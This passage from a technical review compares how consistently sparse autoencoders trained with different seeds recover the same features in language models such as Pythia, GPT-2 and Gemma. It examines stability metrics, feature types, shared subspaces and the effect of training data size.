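Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, common groups get more than their proportional share of latents. The most common group occurs ten times as often as the rarest, but the formula gives it about 25 times as many latents (about 37, compared with one or two).

A single latent can't represent 80 features separately. It may represent a different one of them, or a different blend, in each run, so latents for rare concepts are the least likely to match between runs. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding on Claude 3 Sonnet that concepts below a certain frequency seldom had their own latent.

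A larger simulation had 400,000 features, many of them very rare. The correlation between how often latents activated and how well they matched across runs was weak with 80 latents and strong with 10,000. A larger dictionary learned rarer features, but its rarest latents still agreed least.

### Three runs on Pythia

For the test on a real model, Song and colleagues used the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia 160M. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens with three seeds for each setting. They also trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with two seeds. These are the best PW-MCC scores for each type of SAE:

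| Type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size together. P-Anneal autoencoders start with an L1 penalty and gradually change it into one closer to counting active latents.

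All these scores are well above chance, since two random dictionaries of the Pythia size would score below 0.15. But they are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried about six levels of sparsity for each type and reported the one with the highest agreement. Someone who wanted good reconstruction might have chosen another setting. For TopK on Pythia, the best value was $k = 20$, the lowest they tried, so agreement might have been higher with fewer active latents. For L1 on Pythia, the best penalty was the highest they tried, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

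For the TopK autoencoder on Pythia, the average similarity of matched latents rose steadily with how often they activated:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent in the rarest band activates at most about 1,200 times during training, so it gets very few updates. The pattern is simpler than the one Paulo and Belrose saw on Pythia's MLP, where many unmatched latents activated often.

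Individual latents vary widely around these averages. In the band from 2.4 to 54 activations per million, the standard deviation was 0.30, so some latents recur almost exactly while others have nothing similar in the other run. An auditor would probably be searching the bottom two bands for a rare but dangerous concept.

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation of each latent from the ten passages that activated it most, then rated the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11, based on 20 pairs in each band. There were exceptions, including a pair with a cosine below 0.58 whose explanations were both about the word "yellow" and were rated 9 out of 10 for similarity. At a threshold of 0.7, this pair would count as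 unshared.

### How 0.80 fits with 42% and 30%

Some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results comes from how the studies measure consistency. A matched pair with a cosine of 0.65 counts toward a PW-MCC score but not toward the share of features above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match.

The published figures limit what share of pairs from the TopK runs on Pythia could pass a decoder threshold of 0.7. In one comparison of two runs, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83%) had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7. At least about 54% must be above 0.7, because otherwise the average couldn't reach 0.82. Even this lower limit is above 42%, although requiring the encoders to match as well could reduce the share.

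The averages also differ. The average similarity in Paulo and Belrose's main comparison must be below 0.72, because only the latents with the same partner in both matchings averaged 0.72. Song and colleagues' runs agreed more closely, which must be because the two groups trained their SAEs differently.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from Pythia 160M | output of the sixth MLP | residual stream at layer 8 |
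| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Active latents per token | not stated, perhaps 128 | 20 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Training steps | about 122,000 | about 244,000 |

Paulo and Belrose's experiments suggest that fewer latents and a lower $k$ both raise the overlap. Song and colleagues trained on fewer tokens, which should lower it, but they used much smaller batches, so their SAEs got about twice as many updates. Choosing the sparsity with the best agreement also helped. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time to see how much each contributes.

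The 30% figure comes from a harder case, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. The result on Gemma 2 2B suggests that runs can still agree on a model with 2 billion weights and a dictionary of half as many latents, at least with a favourable choice of $k$. It doesn't show whether they would agree at the scale of Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest dictionaries.

The 2025 version of the paper by Song and colleagues also misdescribes this figure. They cite Paulo and Belrose for overlap as low as 30% "for Standard SAEs", their name for L1 autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose got that figure from TopK autoencoders trained on Llama. The wording makes the low overlap look like a weakness of L1 that TopK might fix. Song and colleagues removed the phrase from the 2026 version.

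### Is TopK more or less stable than L1?

Paulo and Belrose found L1 autoencoders more stable than TopK ones on GPT-2, but Song and colleagues ranked TopK first and L1 last for stability on both Pythia and Gemma.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noted the conflict but did not try to settle it. Their comparison of experimental designs does rule out the explanation that the two groups tested different kinds of randomness. Both groups changed the starting weights between runs and kept the order of the training batches fixed.

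Gerasimov and colleagues later compared five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. A feature again counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
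| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose. With about 60 active latents per token, L1 autoencoders were much more stable than TopK ones but explained about six percentage points less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

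Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully account for the stability of L1, though. The L1 autoencoder with 91 active latents and the TopK autoencoder with 32 explained nearly the same variance, but TopK had about nine times as many unstable features. L1's greater stability came with a denser code. JumpReLU fell between the two in stability. With 93 active latents, it explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had about a third as many unstable features.

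TopK, which limits the number of active latents for each token, and BatchTopK, which limits it across a whole batch, gave almost identical results. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that having a fixed limit causes most of the seed dependence. A penalty such as L1 may reduce this dependence by narrowing the choice among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

That doesn't explain why L1 did so badly in the experiments by Song and colleagues. In the public review discussion of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggested that different rates of dead latents might partly explain the conflict. Dead latents lower PW-MCC, and Song and colleagues saw more of them in their L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders on Pythia than in their TopK and Gated ones. For L1, the distribution of matched similarities peaked near zero.

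Dead latents may explain only part of the L1 autoencoders' lower agreement. If dead latents match at about 0.1 and the live latents in the L1 autoencoders agreed as well as those in the TopK autoencoders, at 0.82, then roughly 48% of the L1 latents would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. That is a lot for a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

The GPT-2 results are consistent with this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues used OpenAI's auxiliary loss against dead latents. L1 autoencoders were the most stable type in their comparison, with only 0.3 to 0.6% of features counted as unstable. A dead latent that stayed near its random starting direction would be counted as unstable, so almost none of the L1 latents can have been dead and still near where they started.

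The subject model may matter as well. L1 autoencoders agreed better than TopK ones on GPT-2, but worse on Pythia and Gemma. Within a single study, JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, so a ranking of types on one model may not hold on another. The L1 recipes also differed, since Gerasimov and colleagues kept every decoder column at length one, while Song and colleagues let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty. Retraining the L1 autoencoders on Pythia with a remedy for dead latents, and comparing only the latents that stay alive, would show how much of the conflict remains.

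## Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2: which features recur

Paulo and Belrose's nine training runs on Pythia showed that some features are much more likely to recur than others, but gave only a rough estimate of how the probability of recurring varies across features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, enough to estimate that probability for each feature.

The main experiment used TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each autoencoder trained on a billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. All the runs received the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

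### How often features come back

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is also the average share of one run's features that have a match in another run, so we can compare it with the earlier pairwise figures. It is higher than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia, under a stricter rule that also compares encoders, and lower than the 94% Leask and colleagues found for L1 autoencoders on GPT-2.

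Few features are close to that average of 0.75. About 52% are stable (a match in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% are unstable (at most 5%), so the remaining 38% must average roughly 0.6. Because the cutoffs are strict, 52% understates how many features a researcher could reasonably expect to find again. A feature that reappears in 90 of the 95 other runs just misses being stable.

Longer training reduces the differences between runs only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion. The unstable share of features fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, so ten times as much data as in the main experiment removed only about a fifth of the unstable features. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. Paulo and Belrose had also found that longer training brings runs closer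 together, but at least in this setting, more training apparently would not be enough to make them agree.

The unstable share varies a lot between models and layers:

| Subject model | Layer | Unstable / stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable / stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
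| Pythia 160M | 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 10 | 6.4% / 46.1% | 11.4% / 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% / 65.3% | 2.1% / 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% / 56.3% | 2.4% / 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

In GPT-2 and Gemma, later layers mostly have fewer unstable features. The effect of dictionary size is less clear than Paulo and Belrose's results suggested. The larger dictionary has a smaller stable share in seven of the nine rows, but its unstable share is larger in five and smaller in four. The jump from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia is so large that something may have gone wrong in training, such as many latents dying. The paper doesn't explain this jump, or why the figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 differ from those of the main experiment, where the settings look the same. Differences of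 a few percentage points in this table probably mean little.

### What the two kinds of feature respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write a short explanation of each feature from passages that activate it. Unstable features mostly respond to a word's spelling. Typical examples are the substring "Tor" at the start of words and words containing "cran", such as "cranberries" or "cranium". Stable features more often respond to a word's meaning or its role in a sentence. Examples include reflexive pronouns, words about peace and calm, and expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

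The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. The pattern has exceptions, such as a stable feature for words starting with L. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly identified whether a feature was stable or unstable from its explanation alone in 88 of 100 new cases.

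These comparisons leave out explanations that scored 0.7 or less on a test of how well they predict where the feature activates. That cutoff is lenient because, as the paper describes the test, 12 of the 14 passages for each feature came from places where it activates, so answering "yes" every time would score about 0.86. Stable features still did better, with a share of perfect scores about 4.5 times as large.

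Unstable features activate on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. An average unstable feature still activates about 1.8 million times in a billion training tokens. Too few updates may explain why the very rarest features fail to recur, but that can't be the main reason for a feature that activates this often.

These frequencies imply that, of the 64 latents active on an average token, about 38 are stable, 3 are unstable and 23 lie in between.

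### Removing features from the reconstruction

An unstable feature could still matter a great deal to GPT-2. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of a random group of features to zero and measured how much explained variance the reconstruction lost. They then ran GPT-2 on the damaged reconstruction and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

Stable features activate more often, so a comparison that removed equal numbers of each would favour them. The researchers therefore compared removing $N$ stable features with removing $4N$ unstable ones. Removing the stable features still reduced explained variance and worsened the predictions much more. Frequency doesn't explain this difference, because at the average rates above, four unstable features together activate about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature.

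Activation size may explain part of this, because stable features more often have very large activations, and zeroing a large activation changes the reconstruction more. The test also averages over ordinary web text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations would barely affect either measure, however important it was then.

Unstable features have a weak effect, which may explain why their directions can depend on the seed. If a latent reduces the reconstruction error only slightly, replacing it with one in a different direction raises the error very little.

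### Different directions, the same space

Two runs can also learn different directions that cover the same space. Suppose one run has three latents in a plane, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two of them, with non-negative activations as the weights. The same is true of three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. But the nearest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

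With more dimensions, the mismatch can be much larger. If two runs each picked 500 perpendicular directions at random in the same 500-dimensional space, a typical direction from one run would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with its best match in the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in the GPT-2 autoencoders. They put the decoder columns of one run's unstable features side by side in a matrix $X$. A singular value decomposition of $X$ gives a set of perpendicular axes, each with a singular value $\sigma_j$ that measures how strongly the columns extend along it. From these they computed the effective rank, a count of the dimensions that the columns mainly use:

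$$\text{ER}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

The unstable features use fewer of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's activations than the stable ones do, as measured by effective rank. If $m$ axes have equal singular values and the rest have singular values of zero, the effective rank is $m$. In groups of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 498 and the stable ones about 620. For features that reappeared in at most 1% of runs, it was about 451.

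The next step was to check whether different runs use the same dimensions. Let $P_a(r)$ be the projection onto the first $r$ axes from run $a$, and let $X_s$ contain the unstable columns from run $s$. The share of those columns that the axes from run $a$ capture is

$$C_{a\to s}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If unstable features pointed into unrelated parts of the space in each run, axes from another run would do much worse than a run's own. In fact they did nearly as well. The individual directions don't recur, but the space they span largely does.

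In a second test that supports this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone. A classifier trained on one run worked almost as well on another. Its F1 score was around 0.7 out of 1. F1 combines the share of unstable features the classifier finds with the share of features it labels unstable that really are.

The shared space is only moderately smaller than the full space, with roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a typical set of directions. The evidence is good that unstable features tend to lie in the same broad region in every run, but weaker that runs find the same small groups of dimensions and differ only in the axes within each group. The larger region may contain many such groups, but a test that pools all the unstable features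 can't separate them.

### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with known features to test whether sharing a low-dimensional space is enough to make features unstable. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 features. Eighty features had unrelated directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each example was the sum of eight equally weighted features. They then trained TopK autoencoders on the data with several seeds.

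The 80 ordinary features recurred in nearly every run and closely matched their true directions. The 20 features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched their true directions poorly. The two groups were built to differ only in the plane, so packing features into a shared low-dimensional space is enough to make them unstable. The same split appeared when the researchers changed the number of dimensions in the shared space and the number of active features. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

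The reappearance probability of 0.25 suggests that many of the learned latents point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they also pick up bits of other features. A latent matches any direction within about 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced latents in a second run would match every direction in the plane. Turning the axes within the plane therefore can't fully explain a probability this low, even in this small model.

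The true features had still left traces in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples where exactly one unstable latent was active, with decoder contribution $\hat{g}$, and computed

$$x - \hat{x} + \hat{g}.$$

If the other active latents are correct, subtracting the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ removes the ordinary features, and adding $\hat{g}$ back leaves approximately the true feature from the plane. The researchers clustered these vectors and used the cluster centres as new decoder directions, which were much closer to the true ones. The method isn't practical yet, because it relied on knowing how many features were in the plane, and retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve explained variance. But it shows that features can be distinct and detectable even when separate SAE runs don't recover them consistently.

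### Concepts with more than one dimension

The autoencoders missed some of the correct features in the artificial data, but for some concepts in real models there may be no correct list of single directions to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that a model seems to represent along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, years on a helix and temperatures along a line. When the researchers gradually moved activations from Wednesday's typical position to Thursday's, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the geometry affects what the model does.

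An SAE can represent such a concept in two main ways. In capture, as Bhalla and colleagues call it, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and their activations give the position on it. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the curve. Many different sets of latents would work either way. For example, one run might have a latent for each day of the week, while another has overlapping latents for the weekend, midweek and so on. Bhalla and colleagues argue that instability between runs can arise naturally from this choice and that the different dictionaries may be equally valid.

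Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama fell between the two. They spread each concept over more latents than its geometry requires, with considerable overlap, which the researchers call dilution. When the concept was the year, some latents responded to the final digit and so activated once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. In tests on artificial manifolds, raising the number of active latents beyond a certain point increased dilution. This fits the finding that TopK autoencoders become less stable as $k$ rises, because more overlapping latents leave more ways to divide the same concept.

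The decoder directions of different SAEs were only weakly aligned, but their latent activations lined up closely on inputs chosen to vary along a particular manifold. This would be expected if the SAEs preserve the same geometry but divide it differently. However, the comparison covered different types of SAE rather than repeated runs of one type, so it supports the explanation of seed dependence only indirectly.

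It is also unclear how much of the instability in GPT-2 this could explain. The researchers picked concepts with an obvious continuous structure, such as temperature, age and colour. Many of the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found respond to word fragments like "Tor" and "cran", which have no obvious place on a curve. Spelling might also have a geometric structure inside the model, but neither study tests this.

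### Similar spaces in different models

If the geometry belongs to the subject model rather than to a particular training run, it might also appear in other models trained on similar text. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries from different models. Decoder directions can't be compared directly across models because the activation spaces differ, so the researchers paired latents that activated on the same tokens and measured whether the paired latents had a similar arrangement in each dictionary. Their main score, SVCCA, measures how well a linear transformation can align the two arrangements, with 1 as a perfect fit.

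For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired latents at random. Groups of latents with related meanings were also similar across models. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairing. A second measure, based on the distances between latents, showed much weaker similarity between the two Gemma models (0.195), though still far above chance.

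These scores apply only to latents that already have a plausible counterpart. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the pairs, after removing those with no shared top tokens, those that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, and those where several latents had the same partner. The results therefore show that the shared part of two dictionaries has a similar layout in both, but they provide little evidence about the latents without counterparts, which the subspace explanation is meant to account for.

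The same method gave mixed results when comparing SAEs trained on one model from two different seeds. On Pythia 70M, the average score was only 0.376, lower than for the two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues trained the Pythia SAEs on just 100 million tokens and thought these SAEs captured features poorly. On a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories, two L1 autoencoders from different seeds scored 0.94. A low score between two dictionaries can therefore reflect how the SAEs were trained as much as any difference between the models.

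### Predicting stability from one run

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter" for SAE features, but measuring stability requires many runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which features would recur using measurements from a single run.

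They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the middle of Pythia 70M, using three seeds and up to a billion tokens. They measured six quantities for each latent. Three describe its activity: how often it activates, how strongly it activates on average, and how much the reconstruction error rises without it. The other three come from the weights: the length of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and its "neighbour crowding", the average cosine between its decoder column and the ten nearest columns in the same dictionary.

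A logistic regression on all six quantities predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869 at $k = 64$, meaning it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave 0.610, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816, followed by the effect on reconstruction at 0.802 and average strength at 0.780. The high score for the effect on reconstruction agrees with the removal experiment on GPT-2.

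"Stable" has a weaker meaning here than in the 96-run study. Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and they excluded features with a match in only one. A feature with a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run would have about a 56% chance of being labeled stable, though it would fall well short of the 95% cutoff. With only three seeds, many labels must therefore be partly due to chance. Predictions improved slightly in a check with five seeds and 500 million tokens, which suggests that noisy labels had limited the classifier.

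The classifier also excludes latents that activated fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. At $k = 64$ this removes only 3% of the dictionary, but someone looking for a rare concept would most need predictions for these rare latents.

### Why crowded features recur

Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected crowded features to be less stable. A direction far from all the others seems like one that every run would have to learn, whereas a crowded region seems to leave room for different runs to learn different directions.

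One possible reason is that matching is easier in a crowded region. Even if a feature's true counterpart is missing from the other run, a neighbouring direction might happen to have a cosine above 0.7. This would fit the subspace account, since a second run could cover the same space without containing the same feature.

To check this, the researchers compared the activations of matched features on the same text. If a match were just a nearby direction, the two latents would often activate on different tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match in the other run, so most matches are real. The correlation was higher in the most crowded regions (0.95) than in the least crowded (0.87). Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts to which every run devotes several latents, while isolated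 features may be accidents of the starting weights.

They present the activation test as evidence against the subspace account, but it rules out only part of that account. The test covers features that have a match in the other runs, while Gerasimov and colleagues mainly explain features that don't. Crowded features could recur as the same features even if the unmatched ones divide a shared space differently in each run.

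The crowding result is also consistent with the lower effective rank of unstable features. Crowding depends on a latent's ten nearest neighbours, while effective rank describes how a whole group is spread out. A few hundred dimensions can hold many nearly perpendicular directions, so unstable features can share a smaller space and still have no close neighbours.

Matching activations also don't prove that two latents have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, by checking whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match from another run. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share of pairs with high decoder cosine similarity, because a close match in direction doesn't guarantee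 the same effect.

### How far the prediction carries

A predictor is most useful if researchers can train it once and apply it to dictionaries that have no repeat runs. The classifier trained on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on Pythia 160M and 410M as classifiers trained on those models. On Pythia 410M, it scored 0.819, compared with 0.831 for the classifier trained on that model.

On GPT-2, the same classifier scored 0.414, worse than guessing. The effect of removing a latent varies about 142 times as widely there as on Pythia 70M, so this quantity outweighed the other five. After Lim and colleagues rescaled all six quantities to their typical range on GPT-2, which requires no repeat runs, the score rose to 0.772. The score also depends on how long the SAE has trained. A classifier fitted to dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same dictionaries after a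 billion tokens. Nobody has tested the method on other types of SAE or at other layers.

The results also changed sharply with $k$. At a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3.4% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of the latents were dead, compared with 1.4% or fewer at the lower settings. Dead latents don't fully explain the drop in stability, because only about 16% of the live ones were stable. Adjusting the matching threshold for each $k$ didn't eliminate the drop either. The classifier's score also fell, to 0.708.

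Lim and colleagues do not settle on a cause. One possible cause is that a code with 256 active latents is barely sparse in a model with only 512 dimensions. With that many directions available for each token, many different combinations could reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so the data would give little reason to favour one dictionary over another. Training the same autoencoders at $k = 256$ on a model whose activations have many more dimensions would help show whether the number of active latents matters in itself or only relative to the number of dimensions.

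## Five million tokens against 500 million: what less data preserves

Using 1% of the usual data would let a lab train autoencoders with many more seeds, layers and sparsity levels. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much would be lost by training autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million. They tested four types (L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK) on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3-8B, with 16,384 or 65,536 latents. On most standard tests, the autoencoders trained on less data did about as well as the reference, but only a minority of their features closely matched its features.

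### Test scores on 1% of the data

The tests come from *SAEBench*, a public benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). Loss recovered measures how well the subject model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations, on a scale from 0 (no better than setting the activations to zero) to 1 (as good as the unaltered model). Sparse probing here checks whether a single latent can identify a given concept. Automated interpretability checks whether a language model's explanation of a latent predicts where it activates.

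The other four tests intervene on latents:

- Spurious correlation removal: does deleting a few latents stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue?
- Targeted probe perturbation: does deleting the latents for one category affect only that category?
- RAVEL: can an intervention change one attribute of something without changing its other attributes?
- Unlearning: does suppressing some latents remove knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact?

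These are the scores for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$. Higher is better on every test.

| Test | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Sparse probing | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
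| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

The 5-million-token autoencoder does about 60% more harm to the model's predictions than the reference, a larger difference than is apparent from the scores for loss recovered. It leaves 2.1% of the damage from zeroing the activations, while the reference leaves 1.3%. At 50 million tokens, the difference is only about 15%.

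Most of the other scores show no clear trend, and much of their variation may be noise. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that full-precision runs on Gemma differing only in their seed varied by 0.0056 on a different sparse-probing score. The drop from 0.787 to 0.729 in the table is about ten times as large, though a score based on a single latent is probably noisier. Ghosh and colleagues also compared budgets across all their Gemma dictionaries of a given type. They had only four BatchTopK pairs, so the lack of a statistically significant difference there is weak evidence that two budgets are equivalent. The twelve L1 pairs are more informative. Their sparse-probing score was 0.018 lower at 5 million tokens than in the reference ($p = 0.008$), but only 0.004 lower at 50 million, which was not significant.

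More data made some scores worse. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma, the measured absorption rate rose from 10% at 5 million tokens to 25% at 500 million. Paulo and Belrose also observed that absorption increases with longer training. On Qwen, one BatchTopK dictionary's score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.273 to slightly below zero.

### Features that match the reference

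Ghosh and colleagues then matched each small dictionary to its reference by Paulo and Belrose's rule, with its threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. These are the percentages of features that passed:

| Subject model | Type | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
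| Pythia 160M | L1 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |

Agreement looks much better without the 0.7 threshold, but a shared partner can mean little when the matched latents have low similarity. For 67% of latents in Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary at 5 million tokens, the two matchings gave the same partner in the reference, but the average decoder similarity of matched latents was only 0.45. In one L1 pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small run's latent responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

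Two dictionaries can get good test scores without learning the same features. Sparse probing needs only one latent that identifies the concept, and both dictionaries can have one even if they share few other features. Reconstruction needs the active latents to add up to the right vector, and many combinations of directions can do that.

### Is 29% close to the maximum?

Two runs on the full 500 million tokens would also disagree somewhat if they started from different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap between 29% and 100% comes from using fewer tokens. If two full runs shared 42% of their features, as Paulo and Belrose's runs did on Pythia, then 29% would be about two-thirds of the achievable maximum, but it would be only about a third if they shared 80%.

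Earlier results suggest that the maximum for Gemma is well above 29%. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56% of features were stable in dictionaries of 16,384 latents at the same layer. Since a stable feature has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, two of those dictionaries must share at least 53% of their features on average. This figure is a rough guide because it is based only on decoder directions and the training settings for those runs were different.

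The paper doesn't state its random seeds, but its examples suggest that the small runs and the reference started from the same weights. Of the three matched pairs of latents it lists, two have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With 16,384 or more latents, independent starts would almost never produce this. A shared start makes agreement easier, so with different seeds the 50-million-token run might well have matched less than 29% of the reference.

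Starting both runs from the same weights could inflate the L1 figures in particular. Latents that die early in both runs keep weights close to their starting values, so they would match each other almost exactly without having learned anything. Counting how many matched latents are dead, or have the same index in both dictionaries, would show whether this happened.

### Fewer activations or fewer updates?

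It is also unclear whether the small runs had fewer optimisation steps as well as less data, because Ghosh and colleagues give conflicting descriptions. They write that they kept the number of steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which gives about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million.

According to the paper, the sparsity penalty takes 5,000 steps to reach full strength, so an L1 run of 2,400 steps would end with the penalty at about half. For the strongest penalty on Gemma, with 16,384 latents, halving the penalty raises the number of active latents in the reference from 84 to 271. The 5-million-token run with that penalty had 83, so the penalty seems to have reached full strength. This means the run either took more steps than the batch size implies or used a shorter warm-up than the paper describes.

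If the small runs did get fewer updates, repeating the same data might have improved their matches. In Liu's experiments on a small arithmetic model, agreement between seeds was still no better than chance when reconstruction levelled off, but it rose with further passes through the same data.

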